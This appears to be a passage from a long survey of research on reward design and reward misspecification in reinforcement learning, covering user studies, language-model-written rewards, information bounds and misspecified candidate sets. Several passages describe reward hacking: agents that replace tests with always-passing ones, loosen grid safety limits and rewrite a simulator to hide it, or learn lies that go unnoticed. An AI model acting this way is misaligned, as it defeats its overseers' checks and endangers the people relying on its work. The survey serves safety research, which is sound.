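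The designers of these functions may have chosen small collision penalties to help the agent learn, since a large penalty can teach a beginner that the safest thing is never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a reasonably good driver, or add a temporary learning aid and phase it out. They also recommend defining such aids separately from the true reward. None of the eight papers in the detailed group that clearly used learning aids explained which rewards were aids and which expressed the goal, so a later user of those functions could not tell them apart.

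Eight of the research teams described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a linear function, trained an agent, watched what it did, then adjusted the function and repeated the process. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed through computer experiments that designers can overfit a reward function to one learning algorithm and its settings, and they saw signs of this when they observed experts at work. The experts also tended to judge how good each action was in a given state, whereas the agent maximises total reward. The +0.1 for dirt on the six-cell grid, which gave the agent an incentive to shuttle until discounting removed it, is a mistake of this kind.

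Judging a finished reward function is hard too. Muslimani and colleagues tested 11 practitioners on a version of the hunger-and-thirst task. Each participant saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from a domain expert, and repeatedly chose which of two reward functions matched the ranking better. Participants picked the one that trained the better agent 65 per cent of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance.

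The researchers then gave them a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares the order in which a person ranks trajectories with the order of their returns. When there are no ties, it is

(P − Q) / (P + Q),

where P is the number of pairs on which the two orders agree and Q the number on which they disagree. A value of 1 means full agreement and −1 a complete reversal. With four outcomes there are six pairs, so a single reversed pair gives (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. With the coefficient in front of them, the practitioners chose correctly 93 per cent of the time. It can only help, of course, if somebody has already ranked the trajectories.

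In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, to tune eight reward weights themselves for a simulated lunar lander. All 11 could see an expert's preferences between 15 pairs of video clips, and the return that their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six practitioners' final rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the other five.

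The unaided group's average was 20 percent, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five people, that is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. The very small samples make the size of the benefit uncertain, but they don't as easily explain why most of the unaided experts failed with eight weights and a clear goal.

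Ratner and colleagues tested whether reward design is hard because one function has to work in every environment. They recruited 30 people online to design rewards for five grid worlds, and 60 more to set four weights for a robot arm moving near a person, a table and a vase. Each person designed both a single reward for all the environments and a separate reward for each. A program then used the separate rewards as evidence about one underlying function. Averaged over the two studies, designing separate rewards took 51 per cent less time and led to 70 per cent less regret in environments the participants had not seen.

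In further tests, the advantage was clearest when each grid world contained three or four of the five terrain types, so people could ignore some of the weights. When every world contained all five, the two methods performed about equally. People seem to cope with a few trade-offs at a time but struggle when every weight affects every case.

All the participants in these experiments had help that Alice would not have. Ratner and colleagues showed people the path that the robot should take, and Muslimani and colleagues supplied an expert's preferences in both studies. The participants also received a list of features sufficient for the task. They only had to find a few numbers, which is the easiest part of the problem, and many of them failed.

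### A guided procedure

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose a procedure for non-experts to turn a task description into a linear reward function.

The designer begins by listing everything she wants and asking why each item matters, until she reaches goals that matter for their own sake. A driver who wants to avoid traffic and roadworks finds that she wants to save time. She then chooses something measurable for each goal, such as the length of the trip in seconds. This usually produces more measurements than she needs, so she draws a diagram showing which ones cause others. An algorithm uses the diagram to pick the cheapest set that accounts for all the measurements. A measurement is accounted for if it is in the set or if all its direct causes are accounted for. Finally, she compares pairs of imaginary outcomes, and each answer rules out the weights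 that conflict with it.

If Alice had asked why she wanted the robot to keep to safe paths, she might have arrived at the goal "keep the robot in working order". That goal covers lava, deep water and everything else that destroys robots, without naming any of them. Asking "why?" therefore reduces the need for a designer to foresee every situation.

The designer still has to think of every fundamental goal, since nothing later in the procedure would reveal a missing one. Each goal needs a measurable stand-in, and if there is none, Shi and Knox advise her to break the goal into more concrete parts. Because an agent may exploit a stand-in, they suggest using several, which are harder to exploit all at once. She must also answer the comparisons without error. Each answer permanently rules out some of the possible weights, so one mistake can exclude the right ones.

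Replacing an outcome in the diagram with its causes is safe only if the designer is right about what causes what. The supervisor who was mistaken about the two switches would have drawn an arrow from "left switch" to "safe state", and might then have rewarded the switch. Shi and Knox prove that their algorithm finds the cheapest set for a given diagram, and they cite known limits on the number of comparisons. They report no experiment or user study, so it is still unknown whether non-experts can supply the goals, measurements and causes.

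### Can the designer write in prose instead?

The example of the worker who walked around the vase suggests an objection to the whole argument. She needed no clause about vases because she already knew what people care about, and language models have learned much of the same from human writing. A current model can recognize that a delivery robot should cross a lawn to avoid lava. So Alice could write "reach the target and don't do anything I would object to", and let a model fill in the rest. AI companies already publish long prose documents on how their models should behave. On this view, the designer can refer to a system that supplies a value for every situation instead of supplying them all herself.

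This objection is serious, and researchers on the other side of the argument anticipated part of it. In 2018, Leike and colleagues assumed that machines could learn people's intentions well enough, partly because most humans manage to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hoped for robots that could consult norms from outside their reward function, which a language model could plausibly let them do. The four premises support the claim that Alice cannot write what she wants as a formula much better than they support the claim that no machine could know what she wants. But the agent still maximises a reward, so the model's knowledge has to get into that reward somehow.

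One way is to have the model write the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tried this with Gemini 3 on three tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and controlling self-driving cars on a motorway. Each task had two hidden reward functions representing different priorities. The researchers again used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how well the model's function ranked trajectories.

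More detailed descriptions of the goal often made little difference. When the hidden priority was to minimise the diabetic patient's health risks, the model's reward function scored 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the kind a careful person might write, and 0.21 with a very detailed one that another model wrote from the hidden function's code. Some goals were easier. When the aim was just to maximise average speed on the motorway, the detailed description led to a perfect score of 1.00.

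The same prose was more useful when the model did not have to write the formula. In the researchers' own method, models first discuss which features matter. A model then reads the description and repeatedly chooses which of two imagined outcomes fits it better, and a program fits the weights to those choices. On the insulin task, this raised the scores from 0.27 and 0.21 to 0.85 and 0.84. This suggests that the model, like the human designers, could judge outcomes against a description much better than it could write a rule for them. Some of the gain may have come from the discussion of features, and the method uses many more calls to the model. It also did not always work. When the goal on the motorway was to balance speed against safe distances, neither this method nor writing the formula directly reached 0.3 from prose.

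Other systems test the formula and revise it. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes one called RDA. A model writes several reward functions as code, and a simulated robot trains on each. The model then watches videos of the results, notes what went wrong and rewrites the code. An earlier system, Eureka, works similarly but revises the code using only statistics.

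The videos mattered in a task where a humanoid robot had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping in contact with it. Eureka's reward led the robot to throw the package. RDA's early attempts had it lean on the package with its torso, which always got the package there but scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. After several revisions, the score rose to 0.68. Over four humanoid tasks, models wrote rewards that scored higher on this measure than those written by human experts, with averages of 0.70 for RDA, 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the experts.

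But somebody has to decide what counts as following the instruction. Lee and colleagues define the problem as finding the reward function R that maximises

S(L(E, R), I),

where L is the learning algorithm, E the environment, I the instruction and S a score for how well the resulting behaviour matches the instruction. RDA searches for R and takes S as given. During the search, the scores came from GPT-5 as it watched the videos. For the final results, GPT-4.1 graded five videos of each trained robot on a five-point scale. The designer no longer has to write R, but S now has to be right about every kind of behaviour that the search turns up.

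This is still progress if judging behaviour is easier than writing a rule for it, as Leike and colleagues assume for many tasks and the insulin results suggest. But the search keeps whatever scores highest, including behaviour that the judge overrates. A judge that watches videos will miss damage outside the frame.

An agent can also know what its designer wants and pursue the judge's approval instead. *Reward Function Design* argues that if a reward depends only on visible behaviour, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Whenever a lie goes unnoticed and succeeds, training reinforces it. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests may understand that the programmer wants working software and still learn to replace the tests with ones that always pass. Better knowledge of human values would not correct this, because the reward does not depend on what the agent knows.

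This is a theoretical argument about how training works, and it applies to language models only to the extent that their abilities come from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating human text. A model that has learned mostly from text may have picked up human habits, including honesty when nobody is checking. The post points out that people often refuse to do harm even when nobody would ever know, and attributes this to rewards that the brain generates from a person's own thoughts, such as imagining how a friend would react. A designer who wanted the same from an agent would need a reward that depends on what the agent is thinking, and a score for visible behaviour, whether written in code or in prose, does not depend on that.

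## How much information a safe reward function needs

A designer who writes a formula, compares pairs of outcomes or describes what she wants in prose passes on some information about her true reward function. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that if the resulting proxy contains less than a minimum amount of this information, an agent that maximises it perfectly will on average fall below a safety threshold. The proof needs strong assumptions, and the minimum can be anything from a few bits to billions of terabytes, depending on quantities that nobody has measured.

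### Outcomes, proxies and bits

The model replaces the step-by-step rewards of the six-cell grid with a single score for the outcome. The outcome can be the entire record of what happens after the agent starts work, and the environment gives the probability of each outcome under each policy. Marklund and colleagues call these rewards consequentialist because they depend only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it. The theorems do not cover training a program to imitate people, because that training scores the program's actions directly.

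The true reward function r* gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer produces the proxy, r̂, before she knows which environment the agent will face. The agent then learns everything about its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

The paper's main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy reward is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It also rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid now risks a catastrophic blackout. A designer who had thought of this trick could have ruled it out, but there are too many other tricks to list.

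The mutual information I(r*; r̂) measures how many bits of information the proxy r̂ contains about the true reward function r*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the designer describes what she wants in a message of k bits, and the proxy depends on r* only through that message, then k is at least I(r*; r̂). This holds whether the message is code, prose or a set of comparisons.

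### What counts as a catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two agents that know nothing about what the designer wants. One also knows nothing about its environment. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. V₀ is the best expected true reward that such an agent can achieve, roughly the value of the world before anyone deploys the agent.

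The other agent knows its environment perfectly and maximises a reward function unrelated to r*, such as an untrained network that turns camera images into numbers. If this agent were superintelligent, it would rearrange the world to produce whichever images scored highest, and people would probably hate the result. Vᵤ is the best expected true reward achievable in this way, and σ is the standard deviation of that reward. Marklund and colleagues expect Vᵤ and σ to be close to zero and V₀ to be much higher. They place the safety threshold T somewhere between Vᵤ + σ/2 and V₀ and call average performance below T catastrophic, so even a modest loss counts as catastrophic if T is close to V₀.

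Marklund and colleagues later criticised their own use of an unrelated goal as a baseline, because it is not obvious that a capable agent pursuing such a goal would do great damage. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* instead uses a course of events that is independent of the designer's preferences and follows the probability distribution with the shortest program. In Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks, this might be a world of random blocks or of empty air. Either would wipe out a city that a player had spent years building. They do not use the worst possible outcome as the baseline because a city designed to horrify the player would be much worse than random blocks or empty air. The change does not affect the theorem below, which assumes that all outcomes chosen without regard to r* have the same expected reward.

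### The theorem and a simple case

An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment can bring that outcome about. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments that the agent might face. Theorem 1 states that if the agent's expected true reward is at least T, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(Bern(T) ‖ Bern(u)), with u = Vᵤ + σ/2.

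Bern(T) stands for a coin that lands heads with probability T. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For two coins it is

T log₂(T/u) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − u)).

A simple case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. One outcome in 100 is safe, and every outcome, safe or unsafe, has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. Marklund and colleagues picture this as a lottery. Somebody sorts the outcomes at random into a million groups and draws one, and only the outcomes in that group are attainable.

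The designer has to write the proxy before a group is drawn. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest, so the proxy amounts to a million recommendations, one for each group. If they contain no information about r*, each is safe 1 per cent of the time. Raising that to 50 per cent takes at least 2.33 bits per group, which is the KL term for T = 0.5 and u = 0.01. As a check, identifying a safe outcome takes about 6.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 100, so doing this in half of the groups and guessing in the rest would use an average of 3.3 bits per group. A better scheme can save only about one bit per group.

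Because the rewards are independent, learning which outcomes are safe in one group does not help with any other, so the bits needed for each group add up. Concentrating on some groups does not reduce the total, because each further improvement within a group takes more bits than the last. The total is therefore at least a million times 2.33 bits. The general proof follows similar steps and adds σ/2 to allow for negative rewards.

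### From kilobytes to billions of terabytes

A requirement of 2.33 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. If the highest attainability is one in a billion, the requirement rises to 2.33 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. Raising the threshold T to 0.99 has a much smaller effect, increasing the KL term from 2.33 bits to 6.5.

This much information would fit in a small file, but it would take a lot of human feedback to convey, because a choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit. At ten seconds per choice, 2.33 million choices would take one person about three years of full-time work, and 2.33 billion would take more than 3,000 years.

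Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger amounts. They say that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a plan for every contingency might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem gives totals this large only when u is tiny. The table shows the minimum for T = 0.5.

| u | KL term | Minimum if p is one in a million | Minimum if p is one in a billion |
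|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.33 bits | 290 kilobytes | 290 megabytes |
| one in a million | 9 bits | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 165 bits | 21 megabytes | 21 gigabytes |
| 2 to the power of −16 trillion | 1 terabyte | 1 million terabytes | 1 billion terabytes |

In the last row, u is one divided by a number with nearly five trillion digits. The length of an outcome's description does not justify such a small value, because the designer only has to identify an outcome that is good enough. If one outcome in a trillion were acceptable, about 40 bits would be enough to identify one, however long its full description was.

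A calculation of u should include only outcomes that can happen. Almost every possible terabyte of log files is noise, so files that record a working grid are extraordinarily rare, but this does not justify a tiny u because a real grid could not produce most of that noise. An agent powerful enough to write anything into the logs could produce the noise, but it could also produce the good files, so attainability would be close to 1 and the designer would need to describe only one good outcome. The largest estimates hold only for an agent that can reach a vast range of terrible outcomes but can hardly ever reach any particular good one.

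### Learning from similar outcomes

Theorem 1 assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that knowing one outcome's reward never helps predict another's. Chess is a counterexample, since the one-line reward in Van Roy's *Reward Learning* (2025) covers every possible position.

The largest estimates also conflict with the assumption that the designer's verdicts are independent. Someone typing ten characters a second, day and night, for 80 years would produce about 25 gigabytes. If the true reward function is what the designer would write given enough time, a million-terabyte function would take her 40 million such lifetimes to type. It is hard to see how she could already have preferences that detailed. More plausibly, her verdicts come from a much smaller set of concerns and are therefore related.

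Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation, and Theorem 2 allows an extreme form of generalisation. It assumes that outcomes fall into known groups, with the same reward within each group and independent rewards between groups. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the highest probability with which the agent can reach any outcome in the most attainable group.

They argue that this hardly helps. Suppose that nothing in the environment is random and that an agent that can reach one outcome in a group can reach them all. A group is then no more attainable than a single outcome, so the minimum does not fall. But if a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent can reach at least one of them 63 per cent of the time, and the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to 3.7.

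Real outcomes presumably fall somewhere in between. "The grid runs as reliably as it did last year" describes a huge number of outcomes, and a capable agent could bring about one of them in almost any environment. If they were all equally good, Theorem 2 would no longer rule out a short specification, although it would not show that any particular specification was safe. But they probably aren't, since a grid can run reliably while the agent spies on its customers. Dividing the outcomes into groups that each deserve a single reward makes each group harder to reach than the whole set, and nobody knows how finely they would have to be divided.

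### Could existing text supply the bits?

The theorems set a minimum for the information in the proxy, but the designer does not have to supply all of it herself. When she asks a language model to score outcomes against a short description, the scores also draw on the model's training text. One terabyte of text contains 8 trillion bits before compression. If one bit in a thousand helped determine which outcomes people want, that terabyte would supply 8 billion bits, more than three times the 2.33 billion needed when p is one in a billion and u is 0.01.

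If a safe reward function required a million terabytes of information, the same text would be far from enough. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters could not store that much either, because it has room for only two terabytes.

The information also has to cover the right outcomes. A very capable agent could bring about situations that nobody has written about, and human writing may give little guidance on them.

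### What the agent can reach, and what it can learn from it

Another assumption is that the true reward function is independent of which results the agent can attain, but the two are related. As Marklund and colleagues note in their later paper, people evolved on Earth, so they want oxygen, which the air contains. People have also spent centuries changing their surroundings to suit themselves, so the state of the world is evidence of what they want.

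The theorem allows a connection between the true reward and which policy leads to which outcome. This is how most policies can be harmless, like the robot that falls over, even though most attainable outcomes are bad. But the same connection could let the agent learn about r* from the environment, and in the simple case, learn almost everything it needs.

In that case, the safe policies lead, in order, to the safe attainable outcomes, and the unsafe policies to the unsafe ones. Suppose that 90 per cent of policies are safe, but only 1 per cent of attainable outcomes are. Of the first 1,000 policies, about 900 lead to the first 900 safe outcomes, which are spread over roughly the first 90,000 attainable outcomes. The other 100 lead to unsafe outcomes, nearly all of them among the first 101 or so. An agent that understood this arrangement could, without any information from the designer, pick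 a policy whose outcome is far down the list and be almost certain that it is safe. The agent in the theorem cannot do this, because it only maximises a proxy fixed in advance.

### How much depends on perfect optimisation

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) reach a similarly bleak conclusion in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, using a different model that does not assume rewards are independent. In this model, people score a finite set of world states from 0 to 1, and the agent's scores may differ from theirs in a limited share of the states. If people give no state a perfect score, a single error in the agent's scores can drive human value to its minimum as the agent's optimising power grows without limit.

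Their example is a railway junction with two switches, and so four possible settings. People give the best setting 0.9 and the one that makes two trains crash 0. An agent could score the other three settings as people do but give the crash 1, and a strong enough optimiser would then choose the crash. With 30 switches there are more than a billion settings, and one error could have the same effect. More errors are tolerable if people consider many states perfect, because a proxy is then catastrophic only if it underrates all of those states as well.

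Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies can pass a test of accuracy, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. In their setup, the agent can also reach every state. A real railway might have an interlock that prevents the crash setting, so the wrong score would do no harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe, since the danger depends on the task, the environment and the available actions.

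Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, but this claim does not automatically extend to the systems that companies train on those objectives. Developers often stop reinforcement learning early and deploy the model with fixed parameters. Once deployed, such a model does not explicitly maximise a consequentialist reward, but Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it might behave as if it did.

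### A little optimisation can help

A proxy with too little information to be safe under perfect optimisation can still be useful under weak optimisation. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". They begin with an agent that chooses at random among the best uninformed policies, and so earns V₀ on average. They then shift its choices gradually towards policies that score well under the proxy:

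P(π) ∝ P₀(π) × exp(λ × f̂(π)),

where P₀ is the starting distribution over policies, f̂(π) is the expected proxy reward of policy π, and λ measures how hard the agent optimises. Theorem 3 states that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero give an expected true reward higher than V₀. The only condition is that there is some chance that the starting policies differ in true value.

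The proof uses a proxy made by multiplying r* by a small number η and adding random noise. Making η smaller reduces the information in the proxy as far as necessary. At λ = 0, the expected true reward rises at a rate of η times the variance of the true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough increase in λ must raise the expected true reward.

The gain may be tiny. Suppose two starting policies are worth 0.9 and 0.7, and η is 0.1. The variance is 0.01 and the initial rate of improvement is 0.001, so raising λ to 0.1 increases the expected true reward from 0.8 to only about 0.8001. The designer also cannot use the theorem to find the best λ, because comparing different values requires the true reward, which she cannot calculate.

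Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a language model close to its version before reinforcement learning or by stopping training early. Cross and colleagues favour quantilizers, agents that choose at random from a top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the best. If a proxy wrongly ranks one disastrous plan first out of 1,000, a maximiser always chooses it, while a quantilizer that draws from the top 10 per cent chooses it once in 100 attempts on average. But when the proxy is right, the quantilizer usually passes over the best plan.

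### Supplying the information later

Marklund and colleagues suggest that continuing to learn the designer's preferences could reduce risk without sacrificing as much capability. In the simple case, the designer needs 2.33 million bits because she has to cover a million groups before one is drawn. If she could wait until the agent knew which group had been drawn, she would need only 2.33 bits.

She could correct the agent as she watched it work, or it could ask her about outcomes it was unsure of. It could also look for evidence of her preferences in the environment, as the agent in the simple case could have done. Van Roy observes that King Midas's story might have ended well if the genie had checked whether he wanted even his food to turn to gold. When outcomes are too long for a person to compare, he suggests that an AI system could choose between them and give a brief reason, and the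 person could then agree or disagree.

The designer would have to supply more information whenever the agent met a situation her earlier answers did not cover. The agent would also have to ask before doing anything irreversible, so it would have to recognise that its proxy might be wrong. The coding agent that loosened the safety limits had no reason to ask, because its proxy scored the result as an improvement.

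## The space of candidate reward functions

Marklund and colleagues' estimates run to millions or billions of bits partly because they let every outcome have its own independent reward. Picking one reward function from a set of a million takes only 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Most attempts to find the true reward function start from a narrowed set of candidates, which helps only if the set contains the intended function.

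### Every possible reward function

In its usual general form, a reward function gives a real number to each combination of a state, an action and the state that follows:

R: S × A × S → ℝ

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions and ℝ the real numbers. One can picture the function as a table with an entry for each combination. Alice's six-cell grid needs 6 × 4 × 6 = 144 entries, and a 10 × 10 grid with four moves needs 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000. Every way of filling in the table is a different reward function, so there are infinitely many. If each entry had to be a whole number from −9 to 9, there would still be so many functions that writing down their number would take more than 51,000 digits.

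In any one environment, most of the entries make no difference. On a grid where every move succeeds, each action in each cell leads to a single next cell, so only 400 entries matter. The other 39,600 describe impossible moves, such as a jump across the map. But the true reward function has to work in every environment the agent may meet, including an icy slope where the robot might slide several cells at once.

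### What the reward can depend on

A designer can also choose a smaller or larger table. The counts below are for the 10 × 10 grid, and the last row assumes that nothing is random.

| The reward depends on | Entries | A wish that it can express |
|---|---|---|
| the current state | 100 | keep off the grass |
| the state and the action | 400 | don't drive downhill on the steep cell |
| the state, the action and the next state | 40,000 | a slip into the pond is worse than driving in slowly from the bank |
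| the whole history of a 20-move run | 1.1 trillion for each starting cell | cross the lawn at most twice |

The first three are Markov reward functions, which depend only on the latest step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) focuses on these because they are standard in reinforcement learning and the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that learning a reward for each is hard.

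All four rows assume that the reward can depend on the actual state of the world, but a robot often has only a camera image. Even if Alice scored every possible image as well as anyone could, a life-size poster of the target would get the same score as the target itself, because the reward depends only on the image and the two images are identical. The reward may still work well in a garden without posters. Alice therefore cannot judge it from the scores alone, because its quality depends on what the robot can find or make in its environment. Scoring a sequence of images would help if the robot's approach revealed that the poster was flat.

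### The pointers problem

People also care about things that neither they nor the agent will ever observe, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that this makes it hard to say what the inputs of the intended function are. They cannot be a person's impressions, because she wants the strangers to be happy, not just look happy. A complete physical description of the world doesn't seem right either, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. In his account, values apply to objects in a person's mental model of the world, such as trees, cars and other people. Most of these are latent variables, which the person infers from what she observes.

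One of his examples is an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She gives a low rank to worlds whose pictures include mass graves, but ranks worlds normally if the same killings happen and no picture reveals them. The system may conclude that she wants killings to stay out of the news. Asking her to rank its possible actions instead would help only if she could predict their consequences.

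The difficulty remains even if the system can read a person's mental model perfectly. If it plans with her model, it inherits her mistakes about how the world works. If it plans with a better model of its own, the things she values may have no counterpart in that model. Wentworth gives the extreme example of someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts.

Unlike ghosts, most of what people value corresponds to something in the world. Wentworth points out that trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien could notice that studying one tree helps to predict others. People also have practice at revising their concepts. Someone who stops believing in ghosts may decide that she really cared about honouring the dead, and a system could try to learn how she would want to make such revisions. Part of the problem is presumably solved once a language model has learned what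 "tree" means, but a designer still has to make the reward depend on the trees themselves rather than on people's beliefs about them.

If Alice wants a healthy lawn but the state records only the colour of the grass, every candidate reward function gives the same score to a healthy lawn and to a dying one that somebody has dyed green.

### Smaller families

Researchers usually shrink the space by choosing a form for the reward function. In a navigation task used by Mindermann and colleagues, a 10 × 10 grid contains 20 objects, some worth approaching and others worth avoiding. The features of a cell are its distances to the objects. A linear reward function then needs 20 weights instead of 40,000 table entries.

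The 20 weights in their experiments each range from −9 to 9. Whole-number weights alone would give 19²⁰, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵, combinations. Their true reward space is a random sample of a million weight combinations, which is sparse in 20 dimensions, since a regular grid of about a million points would allow only two values per weight. The sample may still be dense enough in practice, because many different weights produce the same behaviour. The experimenters also drew the hidden true function from the same million, so the right answer was always among the candidates, which is not guaranteed when the function has to match a human designer's intentions.

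A linear function cannot represent a preference about a combination of features. Suppose Alice objects to driving on wet grass but doesn't mind dry grass or wet dirt. Dry grass and wet dirt must both score 0, so the weights on grass and wetness are both 0, and wet grass scores 0 too. A quadratic function solves this by adding a weight for each product of two features, here grass × wetness. With 20 features, adding all their products, including squares, raises the number of weights from 20 to 230.

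A neural network can learn its own combinations of inputs, and a large enough one can approximate almost any function of them, but it cannot distinguish situations that produce the same inputs. If the perception system outputs only the colour of each cell, poppies and glowing lava may both be "red", and no choice of weights will make the network treat them differently.

Mindermann and colleagues also let the simulated designer choose among linear proxies while the algorithm considered quadratic candidates. Linear proxies limit what the designer can express, but this setup can still work because the algorithm learns from the behaviour a proxy produces, and a quadratic function can explain why the designer preferred that behaviour. If the candidates themselves are too simple, the algorithm cannot infer the right function. In one test, the hidden function was quadratic but the algorithm considered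 only linear candidates. It became confident that one of them was right, and its regret in new environments was high.

### What a prior assumes

Mindermann and colleagues give all their candidates the same prior probability, which sounds neutral. The six-cell grid shows how much such a prior can assume. Let the target be worth 1 and dirt 0.1, as before, and let every weight on grass between −9 and 9 be equally likely. The weight determines what the robot does:

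- below −0.044, it takes the detour;
- between −0.044 and 0.325, it drives across the grass to the target;
- above 0.325, it drives on and off the grass forever and never reaches the target.

An observer with this prior initially thinks there is a 48 per cent chance that Alice wants the robot to churn up her lawn indefinitely, and only a 2 per cent chance that she wants it to take the direct route. If the weights range from −1 to 1 instead, these probabilities become 34 and 18 per cent. A uniform prior over the weights therefore still favours some behaviours over others, and the range of the weights affects how much.

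The prior matters most for features that the evidence does not cover. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot infer the weight of a feature, such as lava, that is absent from the training environment. That weight keeps its prior distribution, which averages about 0 if it is uniform from −9 to 9. In their tests, the agent plans with the average of the remaining candidates. Such an agent would treat lava as harmless, as Alice's proxy did, even though some of those candidates give lava a very negative weight.

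A prior that linked lava to other things that destroy robots would do better, because evidence that Alice fears deep water would then count as evidence about lava. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the general task the value generalization problem. People care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI system has to predict the rest from a limited sample. Where the sample provides no evidence, those predictions come from the prior.

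Leaving a reward function out of the candidate set is the strongest possible assumption against it, because it gives that function a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, so no amount of evidence can raise the probability above zero.

### When the candidates leave something out

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem with a robot arm that carries a cup and learns from a person's pushes. Suppose the person pushes the arm away because it is too close to her, but the robot's candidate reward functions depend only on the cup's distance from the table. Her push also lowers the cup a little. The robot can only interpret the push as a correction to the cup's height, so it learns to carry cups closer to the table.

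The researchers' remedy relies on the idea that people don't waste effort. The robot works out the gentlest push that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

β = k / (2 (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest equivalent push, ‖u‖ is the strength of a push, k is the number of dimensions in which she can push, and β is the reliability parameter of the noisy-rational model. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes almost straight down, so ‖u‖ is close to ‖u*‖ and β is large. A sideways push that lowers the cup by accident is much stronger than it needs to be to lower the cup that far, so β is small. The robot learns less from a push when β is small, and almost nothing when β is small enough.

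Bobu and colleagues first recorded pushes from 12 people to learn what values of β to expect. They then had 12 participants correct the arm in four tasks. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's candidates included the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant worked with both the new method and an ordinary learner that treated every push as reliable.

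When the feature was missing, the new method led to significantly less regret, measured as the gap between the features of the arm's path and those of the intended path. Participants also reported less unintended learning. When the feature was present, the two methods showed no significant difference in regret, so the new method's caution did little harm. The researchers had told participants what to correct, and 10 of the 12 had technical backgrounds, so pushes in an ordinary kitchen may be harder to interpret.

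In a follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to complete demonstrations of a task. The robot considered three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. The researchers gave it a simulated demonstration that was perfect for a fourth goal, keeping the cup away from a person's body. The robot assigned almost equal probability to all the candidates, at the lowest available values of β. In effect, it inferred that none of them explained the demonstration, which an algorithm that fixes β in advance cannot do.

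Neither method lets the robot identify which feature is missing. Adding more features to the family also makes it harder to detect that one is missing. With hundreds of features, some candidate will explain almost any one push, so the robot can detect the problem only after many pushes that no single candidate can explain together.

When a large neural network learns a reward function from many people at once, there may be no function that fits their combined judgements. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyses reward models that convert a language model's answer into a list of features and then into a score. In its smallest example, two-thirds of judgements favour answer A over B, two-thirds favour B over C, and two-thirds favour C over A. Three raters who rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB would produce this pattern. No scores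 can reproduce the cycle, because A would have to score higher than itself. The best a reward model can do is score all three equally and predict an even split for every pair.

Features that cannot distinguish A from C hide the cycle, and richer features expose it. On data about jokes and sushi, Dong and colleagues found that adding features reduced the error from overlooked differences but increased the error from inconsistent preferences. The total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. This is not a good reason to prefer poor features, because a model can always leave extra features unused, so in principle a richer one fits at least as well. The higher totals presumably reflect imperfect fitting, though better fitting would not remove the cycle.

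### Two gates

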